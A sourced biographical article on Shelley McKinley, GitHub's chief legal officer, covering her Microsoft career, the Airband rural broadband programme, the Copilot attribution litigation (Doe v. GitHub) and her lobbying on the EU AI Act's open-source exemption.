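# Shelley McKinley: from Microsoft lawyer to chief legal officer of GitHub

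## From law school to Microsoft's corporate responsibility group

Shelley McKinley is an American technology lawyer who has been the chief legal officer of GitHub since 2021. She heads the company's legal work and much of its public policy work. Before that she spent about sixteen years at Microsoft, GitHub's owner, where she started as a lawyer for product teams, then ran legal and corporate affairs in Europe, and later led the corporate responsibility group.

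GitHub is a website where programmers store code, track changes to it and work on it together. Much of that code is open source, published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 and has since tied it more closely to the rest of the company. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that by October 2026 GitHub was roughly 60% of the way through a move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and that GitHub's chief operating officer was also running developer marketing across Microsoft.

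| When | What |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Bachelor's degree, Austin College |
| 1994 | Juris Doctor, Seattle University |
| 1995 | Admission to practise law in Washington State |
| 1997 | Master of Laws, University of Washington |
| Before 2005 | Law firms in Germany and Seattle, then in-house lawyer at Wizards of the Coast |
| 2005 | Joins Microsoft |
| 2012 | Leads legal and corporate affairs in Germany |
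| By about 2015 | Leads the same work for all of Europe, from Amsterdam |
| By October 2017 | Heads Technology and Corporate Responsibility |
| 2021 | Moves to GitHub |

Most of this information comes from short biographies on company and event websites, the kind a speaker or employer supplies. They are decent evidence of where McKinley worked and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of how much she achieved there.

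### The in-house lawyer

HuffPost's *Shelley McKinley*, a contributor's biography from about 2015, lists the degrees, and Martindale's *Shelley Elaine McKinley*, an entry in a commercial directory of lawyers, gives the years. A Juris Doctor is the standard American professional law degree. A Master of Laws is a further degree that usually takes a year, and McKinley took hers after qualifying to practise.

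The evidence for McKinley's degrees is thin. The years come only from a directory entry, not from a university or bar association record. The biographies agree about the degrees, but this adds little because they probably draw on the same text. Concordia, which runs conferences on public affairs, printed whole sentences identical to HuffPost's. Still, nothing in the biographies conflicts, and it would be strange for a practising lawyer to invent her degrees.

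McKinley began in mergers and acquisitions, mostly for technology clients, then moved to technology contracts, consumer issues and product development. HuffPost reports that she worked at law firms in Germany and Seattle but doesn't name them. The Official Board, a directory of company organisation charts, names the Seattle firm Foster Pepper but gives no source.

Then she became in-house counsel, a lawyer who works directly for the company she advises. While a lawyer at a firm has many clients and tends to see each of them when a document needs drafting or something has gone wrong, an in-house lawyer has one client and is around while products are still being designed. Much of the job is therefore telling colleagues early on what they can't do, or how they might do it differently.

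Before Microsoft, McKinley was an in-house lawyer at Wizards of the Coast, the games publisher that Hasbro owns. HuffPost describes her only as "in-house counsel for Hasbro". Women's Forum's *Shelley McKinley*, a biography for a 2025 event, describes the work as legal support for the games *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. The Official Board's entry combines the two descriptions and gives her title as senior corporate counsel. None of the three gives dates for the post or further details of her work.

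McKinley joined Microsoft in 2005. According to the biography on GitHub's leadership page in July 2021, she started out supporting parts of the Developer Division, which makes tools for programmers. GitHub had an obvious reason to mention this, since it also makes tools for programmers. HuffPost's older biography omits the division and instead lists hardware products, manufacturing and the supply chain, the Xbox games publishing business, and Microsoft Learning, the company's training arm. Martindale's entry dates from when she was a senior attorney at headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and its practice areas (publishing, entertainment, contracts, and intellectual property) fit a games lawyer well.

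The Women's Forum biography also credits McKinley with work on HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, though that work is harder to date. Microsoft first showed HoloLens in January 2015, when she had been in Europe for at least two years. Hardware was part of her job, so she may have worked on it in secret long before the launch, or the biography may overstate her role.

In 2012 McKinley moved to Germany to lead Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs there. She later became associate general counsel in Amsterdam, responsible for all of the company's European subsidiaries. She held that post by about 2015, judging by a HuffPost biography that mentions her ten years at Microsoft.

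The best guide to what the job involved is how Microsoft describes people who have held similar posts since. I4ADA's *Jeff Bullwinkel* (2019) profiles the lawyer who had the European job, also in Amsterdam, two years after McKinley left it. His teams supported commercial transactions and advised on the regulation of intellectual property, cybersecurity, competition and international trade. Microsoft's *Elena M. Grimme* adds privacy and government relations to these duties for the head of Western Europe.

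The job is part law and part politics. The department that negotiates a cloud contract with a German carmaker also talks to ministries about the laws that will apply to that contract. The European Union adopted its general data protection law in 2016, during McKinley's time there, and it very likely took up much of her attention. But her biographies don't link her to any particular law, case or deal from those years.

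### Technology and Corporate Responsibility

By October 2017 McKinley was back in Redmond in a different kind of job, as head of Technology and Corporate Responsibility (TCR). She used that title to sign an October 16 post presenting Microsoft's annual corporate responsibility report (Microsoft, 2017). She was a general manager in March 2018, when *Microsoft to host rural roundtable* (2018) announced her talk in Nebraska. Two years later, Eggerton (2020) called her a vice president.

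TCR covered broadband access, accessibility (making technology usable for people with disabilities), environmental sustainability, human rights and responsible AI. Some biographies also list criminal justice reform and partnerships with universities. Microsoft (2018) wrote in its corporate social responsibility report that the group "drives companywide approaches" to such issues with leaders from the business side. The group's head reported directly to Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, who reported to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. A board committee was also responsible for reviewing the company's policies in these fields.

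McKinley was therefore one person removed from the chief executive, which is close to the top of a company that size. But her group worked by coordinating, which makes credit hard to assign. The October 2017 post, for example, covers accessibility features in Windows and Office, a wind energy purchase for a data centre in Wyoming, and $1.2 billion in donated software and services. The donations came from Microsoft Philanthropies, and product engineers presumably built the features. According to the Women's Forum biography, McKinley drove the development of "world-leading corporate sustainability commitments", which could mean anything from setting the targets to chairing the meetings.

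### Airband, a worked example

Her own role is clearest in rural broadband. Microsoft launched the Airband Initiative in July 2017 to bring fast internet to areas where cable companies saw no profit, and McKinley became one of its main public advocates.

The programme relied on a technology called TV white space, which uses empty television channels. American television channels are six megahertz wide, and some are unused in any given place. Rural areas have few stations and therefore many empty channels. Signals at these frequencies travel farther than Wi-Fi and get through obstacles better, so a single mast can serve scattered farms. A channel that is empty in one county may be busy in the next, so white-space radios check a database of usable frequencies and switch channels when they meet interference. Like Wi-Fi, they need no licence.

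Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Rural Broadband Plan, But Critics Call 'Nonsense'* (2017) described how the plan matched technologies to population density. Satellites would serve places with fewer than two people per square mile, and fixed wireless (a conventional radio link from a mast to a building) could serve those with more than 200. White space was for areas in between, where Microsoft said about 80% of the underserved rural population lived.

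Radios were expensive at $800 each, though Smith suggested the price could fall to $200 within a year. Microsoft also needed help from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves. The company wanted three channels open to unlicensed use nationwide, two that the FCC had already made available and one more.

Microsoft proposed to invest in local providers' networks rather than sell internet service itself. It would take a share of the providers' revenue until it had recovered its money, and spend the proceeds on more networks. It also offered 39 of its patents royalty-free, even to competitors. Microsoft acknowledged in its white paper that the plan would benefit every company that sells cloud services, including itself.

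The first target was two million people by July 2022. In December 2018, Microsoft raised it to three million, with the same deadline, and promised to be working in 25 states within a year (Microsoft, 2018).

In March 2020, McKinley reported in an annual update on Microsoft's policy blog that Airband was in 25 states and had reached 633,000 people who previously had no service, up from 24,000 in 2018. This was still only 21% of the target, with half of the time gone. McKinley called the progress steady and expected it to speed up as partners built their networks. Two of those partners, Wisper Internet and Watch Communications, planned to cover about 1.86 million people between them, which would have closed most of the gap if they delivered.

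That September, the Broadband Commission (2020), a United Nations-backed body, carried a Microsoft article on its site that gave a total of 1.2 million as of 31 March 2020. That is nearly double McKinley's figure of 633,000, for a date less than four weeks after her post. Many networks may have gone live in March, but more likely her figure was already some months old when she used it. Both numbers are Microsoft's own, and the stated goal was to provide access to broadband, which is different from counting the households that bought it.

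In her update, McKinley also argues that inaccurate broadband maps can keep communities from getting connected. The FCC counted more than 21 million Americans without access to broadband, while the research site BroadbandNow estimated 42 million. Officials use federal data to allocate subsidies, so a village wrongly listed as connected will struggle to get funding. This argument is the most persuasive part of the post, and it doesn't depend on white space.

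The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB, 2017), the trade group for American radio and television stations, wanted the plan stopped. It said it was "the height of arrogance" for a $540 billion company to demand free airwaves after declining to bid for TV frequencies at a recent government auction. It also called Microsoft's white-space devices an "unmitigated failure" and warned that viewers could lose programmes.

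Smith replied that the quarrel was over one channel, six megahertz wide. Broadcasters had 200 megahertz that they weren't paying for, he pointed out, and Microsoft was asking for 18 to belong to the public. That is a good answer on fairness, but it doesn't address the charge of failure. Michael Calabrese of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group, came closer to addressing that charge in comments to EE World. He said small rural operators and school districts already used these channels, and use would grow exponentially if the FCC settled which ones would stay vacant. On this view, manufacturers and providers were holding back because the rules might change.

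The argument had changed little four years later. In May 2021 Microsoft asked the FCC to reconsider a ruling that let television signals spill over a wider area, complaining that it worsened "an already-difficult environment" for white space. Patrick McFadden, the NAB's deputy general counsel, replied that only about 800 white-space devices were operating in the country almost ten years after the FCC first allowed the technology, TV Technology's *NAB Calls TV White Spaces Effort a "Google Glass-Level Disappointment"* reported. Eggerton's *NAB Brands Microsoft's Airband a Failed Science Fair Project* recounted McFadden's joke that filings from Microsoft and its allies would soon outnumber the devices.

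The NAB's count deserves some caution because its members were competing for the same airwaves, but it need not contradict Microsoft's. Airband's partners used a mix of technologies from the start, and 800 devices could not have connected anywhere near 1.2 million people. If both figures are roughly right, Airband brought service to many rural Americans, mostly without the technology Microsoft had promoted hardest. McKinley was making a broader case by April 2019, when WIA's *Microsoft's Shelley McKinley on Wireless Technology's Role* (2019) presented fixed wireless in general as an underused answer to the rural divide.

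### How much of the job was AI

The Women's Forum biography lists responsible AI among the efforts McKinley oversaw at TCR. The extent of her involvement matters because she later made statements on AI law.

The biographies from her TCR years list the group's fields differently. *Shelley McKinley*, written for a G7 event, puts leadership on the responsible use of AI first. Concordia's version lists "AI Ethics" fourth of five, after rural broadband. Devex's *Shelley McKinley*, on a site for people who work in international development, doesn't mention AI. Neither does Quartz's *Shelley McKinley*, which lists broadband, disability, sustainability and human rights. The group's work may have changed over time, but it seems at least as likely that whoever supplied these texts chose the fields to suit the audience.

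Her published writing is mostly about internet access. Her author page on Microsoft's policy blog lists eight posts from October 2017 to March 2020. Seven are about broadband, on topics such as white space in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, grants to start-ups (two posts) and rural veterans (one post). The eighth, on the 2017 responsibility report, mentions AI only in passing. Her two opinion articles for Devex, which Microsoft sponsored, are also about internet access.

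Blog posts are limited evidence of how an executive divided her time between Airband and AI. Airband depended on action by the FCC and Congress, so someone had to argue for it in public. Internal rules on AI didn't require public advocacy, and an executive could spend half the week on them without writing a blog post.

The talk in Nebraska is more telling, because AI was on the programme. McKinley was to discuss using technology "such as artificial intelligence" for environmental sustainability, for people with disabilities and for training workers. In both the talk and AI for Earth, the environmental programme in her first post, AI is a tool for some other good purpose. Most people would understand "AI ethics" to mean something different, such as deciding which AI systems Microsoft should refuse to sell or how to test one for bias before release.

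In 2019 Microsoft gave that second job its own office, the Office of Responsible AI, run by Natasha Crampton, another of the company's lawyers. Microsoft's (2019) corporate responsibility report has a section on AI, in a different chapter from broadband. According to the G7 biography, TCR was in charge of the company's responsibility reporting, so McKinley's group probably contributed to at least that section.

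McKinley may also have supervised some of the AI work, and "oversaw" would be a fair word for that. But nothing dated from her years at TCR shows her writing or enforcing Microsoft's AI rules, while many posts show her work on broadband.

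## What the chief legal officer of GitHub does

McKinley was chief legal officer of GitHub by 26 July 2021, when an archived copy of the company's *Our leadership* page listed her. Her 2025 Women's Forum biography also gives 2021 as the year she joined GitHub. Neither page gives the month she joined or names a predecessor, and it isn't clear that she had one.

GitHub released the first preview of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, on 29 June 2021, less than four weeks before the date on that copy. Depending on which month McKinley arrived, she either advised on whether to release Copilot or took over a product that programmers were already using and arguing about.

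McKinley had two titles from the start. Women's Forum biographies from 2021 and 2025 list her as both a vice president at Microsoft and the chief legal officer of GitHub. GitHub stayed a separate corporation after Microsoft bought it, with its own chief executive and lawyers. McKinley was already a Microsoft vice president when she ran TCR, the corporate responsibility group. None of her biographies mentions separate duties at Microsoft after 2021, so the vice presidency was probably a rank she kept rather than a second job.

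The double position could still be awkward. Programmers trust GitHub with their code partly because it serves everyone, including Microsoft's competitors, while Microsoft wants to sell AI tools built partly with that code. GitHub's chief legal officer works for the company, not its users, and some of those users sued GitHub over Copilot.

### The six teams

GitHub listed six teams under McKinley: Trust and Safety, Social Impact, Developer Policy, Product and Regulatory Legal, Commercial Legal, and Legal Operations. Her entry on GitHub's page in October 2025 was identical to the one from July 2021, although she was the only executive on both versions. The list is therefore better evidence of what the job was at the start than of what it was in 2025. The Women's Forum's 2025 biography, for instance, adds accessibility to her duties.

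Half of these teams would exist at almost any large software company. Commercial Legal negotiates contracts with customers and suppliers. Product and Regulatory Legal advises engineers on new features before release, work McKinley did in her first years at Microsoft. Legal Operations manages budgets, software and the hiring of outside law firms.

Trust and Safety sets and enforces the rules on what users may post. Some of this work concerns harassment or malicious software, and a good deal concerns copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, a website can avoid liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. The user can send a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the material unless the complainant goes to court. GitHub publishes the complaints it acts on and releases regular totals, most recently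 in the September 2026 post *Developer policy update* (Tucker, 2026).

In March 2023, Twitter complained that a GitHub user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast had posted parts of its source code, and GitHub took the code down the same day. The takedown was a simple decision because nobody seriously disputed who owned the code. Twitter also sought a court order to make GitHub identify the user.

The case of youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, was much harder. In October 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) demanded that GitHub remove it under Section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans tools for getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works. GitHub complied, then restored the program three weeks later, after lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that it didn't break any lock. GitHub also promised expert review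 of future complaints of this kind, a policy McKinley later inherited, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves.

Under McKinley, GitHub made the same argument in court. Yout, a website for saving audio and video from streaming services, had asked a judge to declare its service lawful and lost. When Yout appealed, in *Yout v. RIAA*, GitHub warned in a 2023 brief that a broad reading of Section 1201 could threaten ordinary programming tools. GitHub had its own interest in the case because it hosts many programs that fetch things from websites, but its worry is reasonable. Any browser also fetches a file and assembles it for the user, and a vague definition of a "lock" makes it hard to say which programs are illegal.

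GitHub's Developer Policy team, which works with lawmakers on rules affecting software developers, also spends time on Section 1201. Every three years, American officials decide which activities to exempt from the section's ban. GitHub took part in earlier rounds, and the next is due in 2027. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026), the ban affects security research, software repair, accessibility, and efforts to make programs work together.

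The same article covers *Cox v. Sony*, a case about how far an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy. The ruling requires proof of intent, so a platform doesn't have to police everything in advance for possible infringement. This matters a great deal to GitHub, which could not check the ownership of all the code it hosts. The policy team also follows state policy, which Tucker's update also covers.

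Social Impact helps nonprofits and other public-interest groups use GitHub and open source. Of the six teams, it is closest to what McKinley did at TCR.

### Copilot and the code it learned from

Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub built it with OpenAI, using a modified version of OpenAI's Codex model, and sells it by subscription. The model learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of public code, including all the public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. It uses those patterns to predict the most likely continuation of what the programmer has written.

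Most of that code was open source, and open-source licences usually come with conditions. The most common condition is attribution, which means that anyone who copies the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Credit may be all a volunteer receives for years of work. The developers complain that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code without the licence, name or notice. The person who accepts the suggestion can't restore the credit, because Copilot doesn't show whose code it is.

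GitHub argued that training on public code is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Friedman, then its chief executive, said so publicly when the preview came out. The company also argued that Copilot mostly writes new code. Its own early study found that about 0.1% of suggestions contained passages copied from the training data. That rate sounds negligible to someone using Copilot, but less so to someone whose code was copied, because the tool makes so many suggestions.

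In 2022 GitHub added a Copilot filter that users or their employers can turn on. It compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hides the suggestion if they match. A later feature can show the match instead, with links to where the code appears and the licences that apply there. This comes much closer to what the developers wanted, because a programmer who knows the source can follow the licence. Neither feature helps much when Copilot has changed the code enough to avoid a match.

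In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products, including GitHub's, if they were sued for copyright infringement over the output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Customers had to keep the built-in filters on. Microsoft was betting that such claims would be rare or weak, and it had better information than its customers about the risk. The promise was also a good way to sell Copilot to companies whose lawyers were nervous. But it did nothing for the developers, who would now face Microsoft's lawyers even if they sued a small company that had used their code.

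### *Doe v. GitHub*

Anonymous developers filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reported. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, their claims included DMCA violations, fraud, interference with contracts and unjust enrichment, and Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the complaint in May 2023.

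A further ruling in 2024 dismissed the remaining DMCA claim, and the developers could not refile it. They also lost their requests for punitive damages and for the profits they said the companies had unjustly made. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* noted that Tigar let them continue with a claim that the companies had broken open-source licences, which courts can treat as contracts.

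The developers appealed on the DMCA claim while the rest of the case was still open. The claim is based on Section 1202(b), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. In *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), they accused the companies of intentionally removing this information from their code and knowingly distributing copies without it. They also argued that the law doesn't require the copy to be identical to the original.

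The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the developers on 16 September 2026. However, Judge Miller (2026) held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that they had a right to sue, because they had plausibly shown a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. The complaint gave examples in which Copilot had produced "essentially verbatim" copies.

The plaintiffs lost on the meaning of "remove". In the court's view, Copilot produces a new work that never had the author's name on it, rather than stripping the name from an existing copy, and the law doesn't cover leaving a name out. This is a natural reading of the words, but it has an odd result. Copying a file and deleting the notice may break the law, while generating nearly the same file by machine without the notice doesn't, at least under this section of the law.

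The developers also had a theory that the companies removed the notices earlier, when they prepared the code for training. This "input" theory fits the word "remove" much better, since the copies still had notices on them at that stage. The court refused to consider it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the developers had forfeited the theory by not giving enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Another group of developers could presumably raise it in a new case.

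The ruling is therefore narrower than some of the reaction to it suggested. The court never decided whether training on the code was lawful, and none of the remaining claims was for ordinary copyright infringement, where fair use would be the main defence. Yet the full title of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), from a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting GitHub, says that the court "saves AI Training". The body of the article is more careful, acknowledging that AI-generated code can still lead to liability and that a close resemblance between two works can still be evidence that someone removed a notice.

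GitHub also had support from outside the industry. The EFF, whose lawyers had defended youtube-dl against the RIAA, filed a brief. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the decision a big win for programmers and internet users. The EFF was concerned that a right to sue over missing credit would reach far beyond AI companies. That concern is consistent with its position on youtube-dl and makes it harder to treat the case as a simple fight between big companies and small developers.

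Two contract claims were still in the complaint when the court ruled, and the appeal didn't cover them. They are closer to the developers' original grievance, that GitHub had ignored the terms on which they shared their work. It is less clear what the developers could win, because they gave the code away for free and a court would have to put a price on the missing credit. Tigar has already ruled out punitive damages.

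### How central was McKinley to Copilot?

The Women's Forum's 2025 biography credits McKinley with "a central role in introducing generative AI to the world through GitHub Copilot". A speaker biography for a technology conference in Rio goes further, saying her work "ensures" that GitHub's AI tools are compliant and trustworthy, which no lawyer can guarantee. GitHub's own biography of her doesn't mention Copilot, perhaps only because nobody had updated it since 2021.

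McKinley discussed her work in *Eat Your Own Dog Food*, a 2025 episode of the legal careers podcast Lessons I Learned in Law. The episode notes describe a "behind-the-scenes look" at Copilot's early days and at advising on a technology before the law has caught up. They also mention making smart bets and combining legal with non-legal expertise. The notes are decent evidence that she advised on Copilot early on. It would be surprising if she hadn't, since there was no settled law on training AI with other people's code and GitHub needed advice on whether the risk was worth taking.

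"Central" is a stronger claim, and others share the credit. On its page, GitHub credits Mario Rodriguez, its chief product officer, with launching and growing Copilot. Dave Green, who joined GitHub in 2021 as vice president of legal, had spent 14 years at Microsoft, where he led intellectual property lawyers and developed copyright strategies that covered AI. According to his biography, his work shaped "many of the foundational copyright laws addressing AI model training", which is hard to take literally because little such law existed. Still, Green may well have provided much of the detailed copyright advice on Copilot.

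Evidence could settle the matter in McKinley's favour if it showed that she approved the 2021 preview, insisted on the filter before the paid release in June 2022, or persuaded Microsoft to cover customers' legal costs. An account from one of the engineers would also be enough. Without such evidence, the safest reading is that McKinley led the legal department while Copilot grew from a preview into a major product, and that she took part in the decisions about its legal risks.

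### GitHub without a chief executive

In August 2025 Thomas Dohmke, who had succeeded Friedman as chief executive in November 2021, announced on GitHub's blog that he was stepping down to build something new. Microsoft didn't plan to replace him. GitHub's leaders would report to CoreAI, a recently formed Microsoft division under Jay Parikh, a former head of engineering at Meta, according to Channel Insider's *GitHub CEO Steps Down as Microsoft Tightens AI Integration*. Dohmke stayed until the end of the year to help with the transition. PPC Land's *GitHub loses independence as Microsoft absorbs developer platform into CoreAI* described the reorganization as the end of GitHub's operational independence.

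It also made McKinley's position less certain. A chief legal officer usually advises a chief executive, which GitHub would no longer have. Microsoft already has a large legal department, which could absorb a subsidiary's lawyers fairly easily.

GitHub's page still listed McKinley as chief legal officer in October 2025. An unofficial copy of the page stored in April 2026 no longer includes her. It lists Green as associate general counsel, in charge of developer policy, commercial and employment law, product advice, cybersecurity and privacy. Those areas cover roughly half of McKinley's old teams and leave out Trust and Safety, Social Impact and Legal Operations.

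If the copy is accurate, GitHub may have split up the job instead of giving it to a successor. Green's title also suggests this, since associate general counsel is a rank in Microsoft's legal department that McKinley held in Amsterdam. But an unofficial copy is weak evidence for such an important change, and there is no known announcement from GitHub, Microsoft or McKinley of a departure or a new post. GitHub's own page last confirms her as chief legal officer in October 2025, and her position since then is unconfirmed.

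## How McKinley came to speak on AI regulation

As chief legal officer, McKinley also became one of GitHub's public voices on AI law, a role in which a company's lawyer tells lawmakers and journalists what the company wants from a law and why. In its 2023 blog post *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, however, GitHub said it had represented the open-source community in EU talks on AI since 2021.

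Nobody elected GitHub to do that. Often this matters little, because a law that frightens people out of publishing code hurts both them and GitHub. But their interests can differ, as they did over Copilot.

### From a democracy pledge to AI law

McKinley's early appearances as GitHub's advocate had little to do with AI. OpenForum Europe's *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2022* lists her as a speaker at an online event that February. The sessions covered digital sovereignty, Covid certificates, software security and chip shortages, but not AI, although the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021.

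Later in 2022, GitHub signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy, a Danish government initiative to make technology serve democracy and human rights. The announcement, *Why we signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy*, carries McKinley's byline and is the only post on her GitHub author page. It covers content moderation, the open internet and GitHub's efforts to stay available to developers in Iran, but doesn't mention AI.

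The pledge committed GitHub to very little. In TechTarget's *Tech for democracy gains traction but may pay lip service*, the analyst Holger Mueller pointed out that companies don't have to prove they are keeping it. Another analyst, Vernon Keenan, complained that it leaves "shared democratic values" undefined.

GitHub's best-known early statement on AI law came from Dohmke, then its chief executive. He spoke in Brussels in February 2023, at the next edition of the same summit, and told the audience it was his first speech on public policy. In the published text, GitHub's *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023), he argued that the AI Act, then a draft, should exempt open-source developers. He said the burden should fall on "entities shipping products", because many of those developers were volunteers without compliance departments. His speech built on recommendations GitHub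 had made to the European Parliament.

McKinley's article appeared in *Fortune* on 17 July 2023. Nine days later GitHub shared *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a policy paper it had signed with the AI research group EleutherAI and four other organisations. Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager at GitHub, explained the paper in the Tech Brew article *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*.

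The article and the paper overlap closely. In *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*, McKinley (2023) wanted requirements on the largest models to be "calibrated to model risk level" and "capable of being implemented", and the coalition used almost the same words. Her article, the paper and Dohmke's speech also share an estimate that open source adds up to €95 billion to the EU's economy. Her article looks like one signed version of a company position that several people helped to write.

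That is normal for an executive, but it makes it hard to check the claim in her 2025 Women's Forum biography that she was "instrumental in shaping" GitHub's approach to AI governance and open-source policy. The policy team worked for her, so she may have set the position that Dohmke and Cihon presented, but the public documents would look much the same if she had only approved it.

In 2024 she took the message to other countries. While a Senate committee was preparing its report on AI, the Australian news site Capital Brief reported that she wanted any regulation in Australia to be "pro-developer". She also gave an interview for The Asian Banker's *GitHub on responsible AI, bridging innovation and regulation*. That October she met members of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique in Paris, according to its *“OFF-The-Record Meeting” with Shelley McKinley*.

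### The argument in *Fortune*

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets heavy duties for high-risk ones, such as AI in critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Chatbots and image generators must make clear that AI is involved, while spam filters and similar tools have no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The 2023 drafts mostly called these foundation models. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that the law applies to developers outside Europe if they put a system or model on the EU market.

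When McKinley wrote, the EU's three lawmaking bodies were about to negotiate the final text. Her argument had four steps:

1. AI can cause real harm, so governments need rules.
2. Open development makes AI easier to inspect and study.
3. Duties written for finished products don't fit people who share components.
4. The duties should therefore fall on whoever builds those components into a product.

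McKinley's examples of harm from AI were misinformation and biased decisions that affect people's opportunities, and she supported the Act's risk-based approach. Biased decisions suit her conclusion well, because the company that sells or uses a biased hiring tool is the obvious one to regulate. Her conclusion is harder to defend for a powerful model that anyone can download and misuse.

She pointed out that open-source developers had pioneered model cards and datasheets, which document what a model can do and what data went into it. Open models also let academics study how AI works inside. The coalition's paper gives an example of the benefits. Lensa, an app that turns photos into illustrated portraits, produced sexualised images of women. It ran on Stable Diffusion, an open model whose training data was public. A reporter could therefore search that data and find specific images that encouraged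 the behaviour, which outsiders could not have done with a closed model.

But publishing a model gives it to people with bad intentions too. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued in September 2023 that some highly capable models may be too risky to release openly. Users can remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harmful purposes, and the developer can't take it back.

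McKinley had a partial answer, since she asked for duties in proportion to a model's risk. The coalition was more specific. It conceded that openness alone doesn't ensure good outcomes, and it proposed extra duties for models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold that a new EU AI Office would set. This is reasonable for most models but less reassuring for the most dangerous ones, because tests and documents can't undo a release.

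McKinley's strongest claim is about product duties. She asked how academics, nonprofits and open-source developers could comply with obligations "tailored for products", and the coalition explained in detail why they might not. Parliament's draft required a quality management system, which usually depends on having a final product and staff who know the law. It also required developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had operated for nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity. Developers also had to report energy use, and EleutherAI explained separately that its cloud providers treated some of that information as proprietary.

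*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raised a similar complaint about the final law, arguing that legislators had not accounted for the common practice of publishing code and models on sites like GitHub alongside scientific papers.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, made a harsher charge over a later dispute in California, that companies use sympathetic volunteers to protect their own business. In June 2026 GitHub and three other companies opposed a proposal to make AI developers revoke the licences of users who broke transparency rules. GitHub objected that open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable. Kühn replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026) that GitHub hadn't named a single AI system the rule would harm, and that the systems in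 wide use weren't open source.

The charge is weaker against the European campaign, in which the coalition did name projects at risk. One was EleutherAI, which had released its training data and code as well as its models. Four of the six signatories were nonprofits.

Still, GitHub had its own stake in the outcome. The coalition also supported a provision that hosting AI components in an open repository doesn't count as putting them on the market. That protects volunteers, but also GitHub, whose business is hosting repositories. McKinley's *Fortune* article gives her job title but doesn't mention that Microsoft owns GitHub or that GitHub sells an AI product, both of which would have been useful for readers to know.

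The last step, putting the duties on product makers, follows a familiar rule in software. If a carmaker uses a free code library, the carmaker, not the library's author, is responsible for the car. This rule is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can read the library's source code, but much of a model's behaviour comes from its training, which isn't visible in the finished model. The coalition made this point when explaining why documentation matters.

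McKinley wanted the law to encourage, but not require, open-source developers to document their work. A manufacturer could then be responsible for a model it has no way to understand. The best reply is that manufacturers can choose well-documented models, and will have a strong reason to if they are the ones who must comply.

### What the final law exempts

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its open-source exemption consists of several provisions, and this table follows Osborne's account of them.

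| What someone releases openly | Duties the exemption removes | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal-risk AI system | None, because it had none | None |
| A banned or high-risk system, or one with disclosure duties | None | All |
| A tool or component used in a high-risk system (but not a general-purpose model) | Written documentation for the system's provider | Any that apply for other reasons |
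| A general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, and an EU representative for foreign developers | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | None | All, including testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |

The exemption therefore does almost nothing for complete AI systems. It helps people who share ordinary models or components more, but they lose it if they charge for their work. Posting a component in an open repository doesn't count as charging.

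McKinley got much of what she asked for. The Act places heavier duties on riskier models. For ordinary models, it doesn't require the quality management system that the coalition had called the biggest obstacle. The law is in one respect more lenient than the coalition's proposal, which would have kept technical documentation as a basic duty for every foundation model on the market. Dohmke's broader request, to exempt open-source developers from the Act altogether, failed.

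It is hard to know how much of this was due to GitHub, let alone McKinley. Parliament had written an open-source exemption into its draft before her article appeared, and GitHub was among many groups lobbying for one.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of the exemption for AI systems, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. The provisions on models are probably unchanged too. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, none of them to the open-source rules, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that existing duties on general-purpose models still apply.

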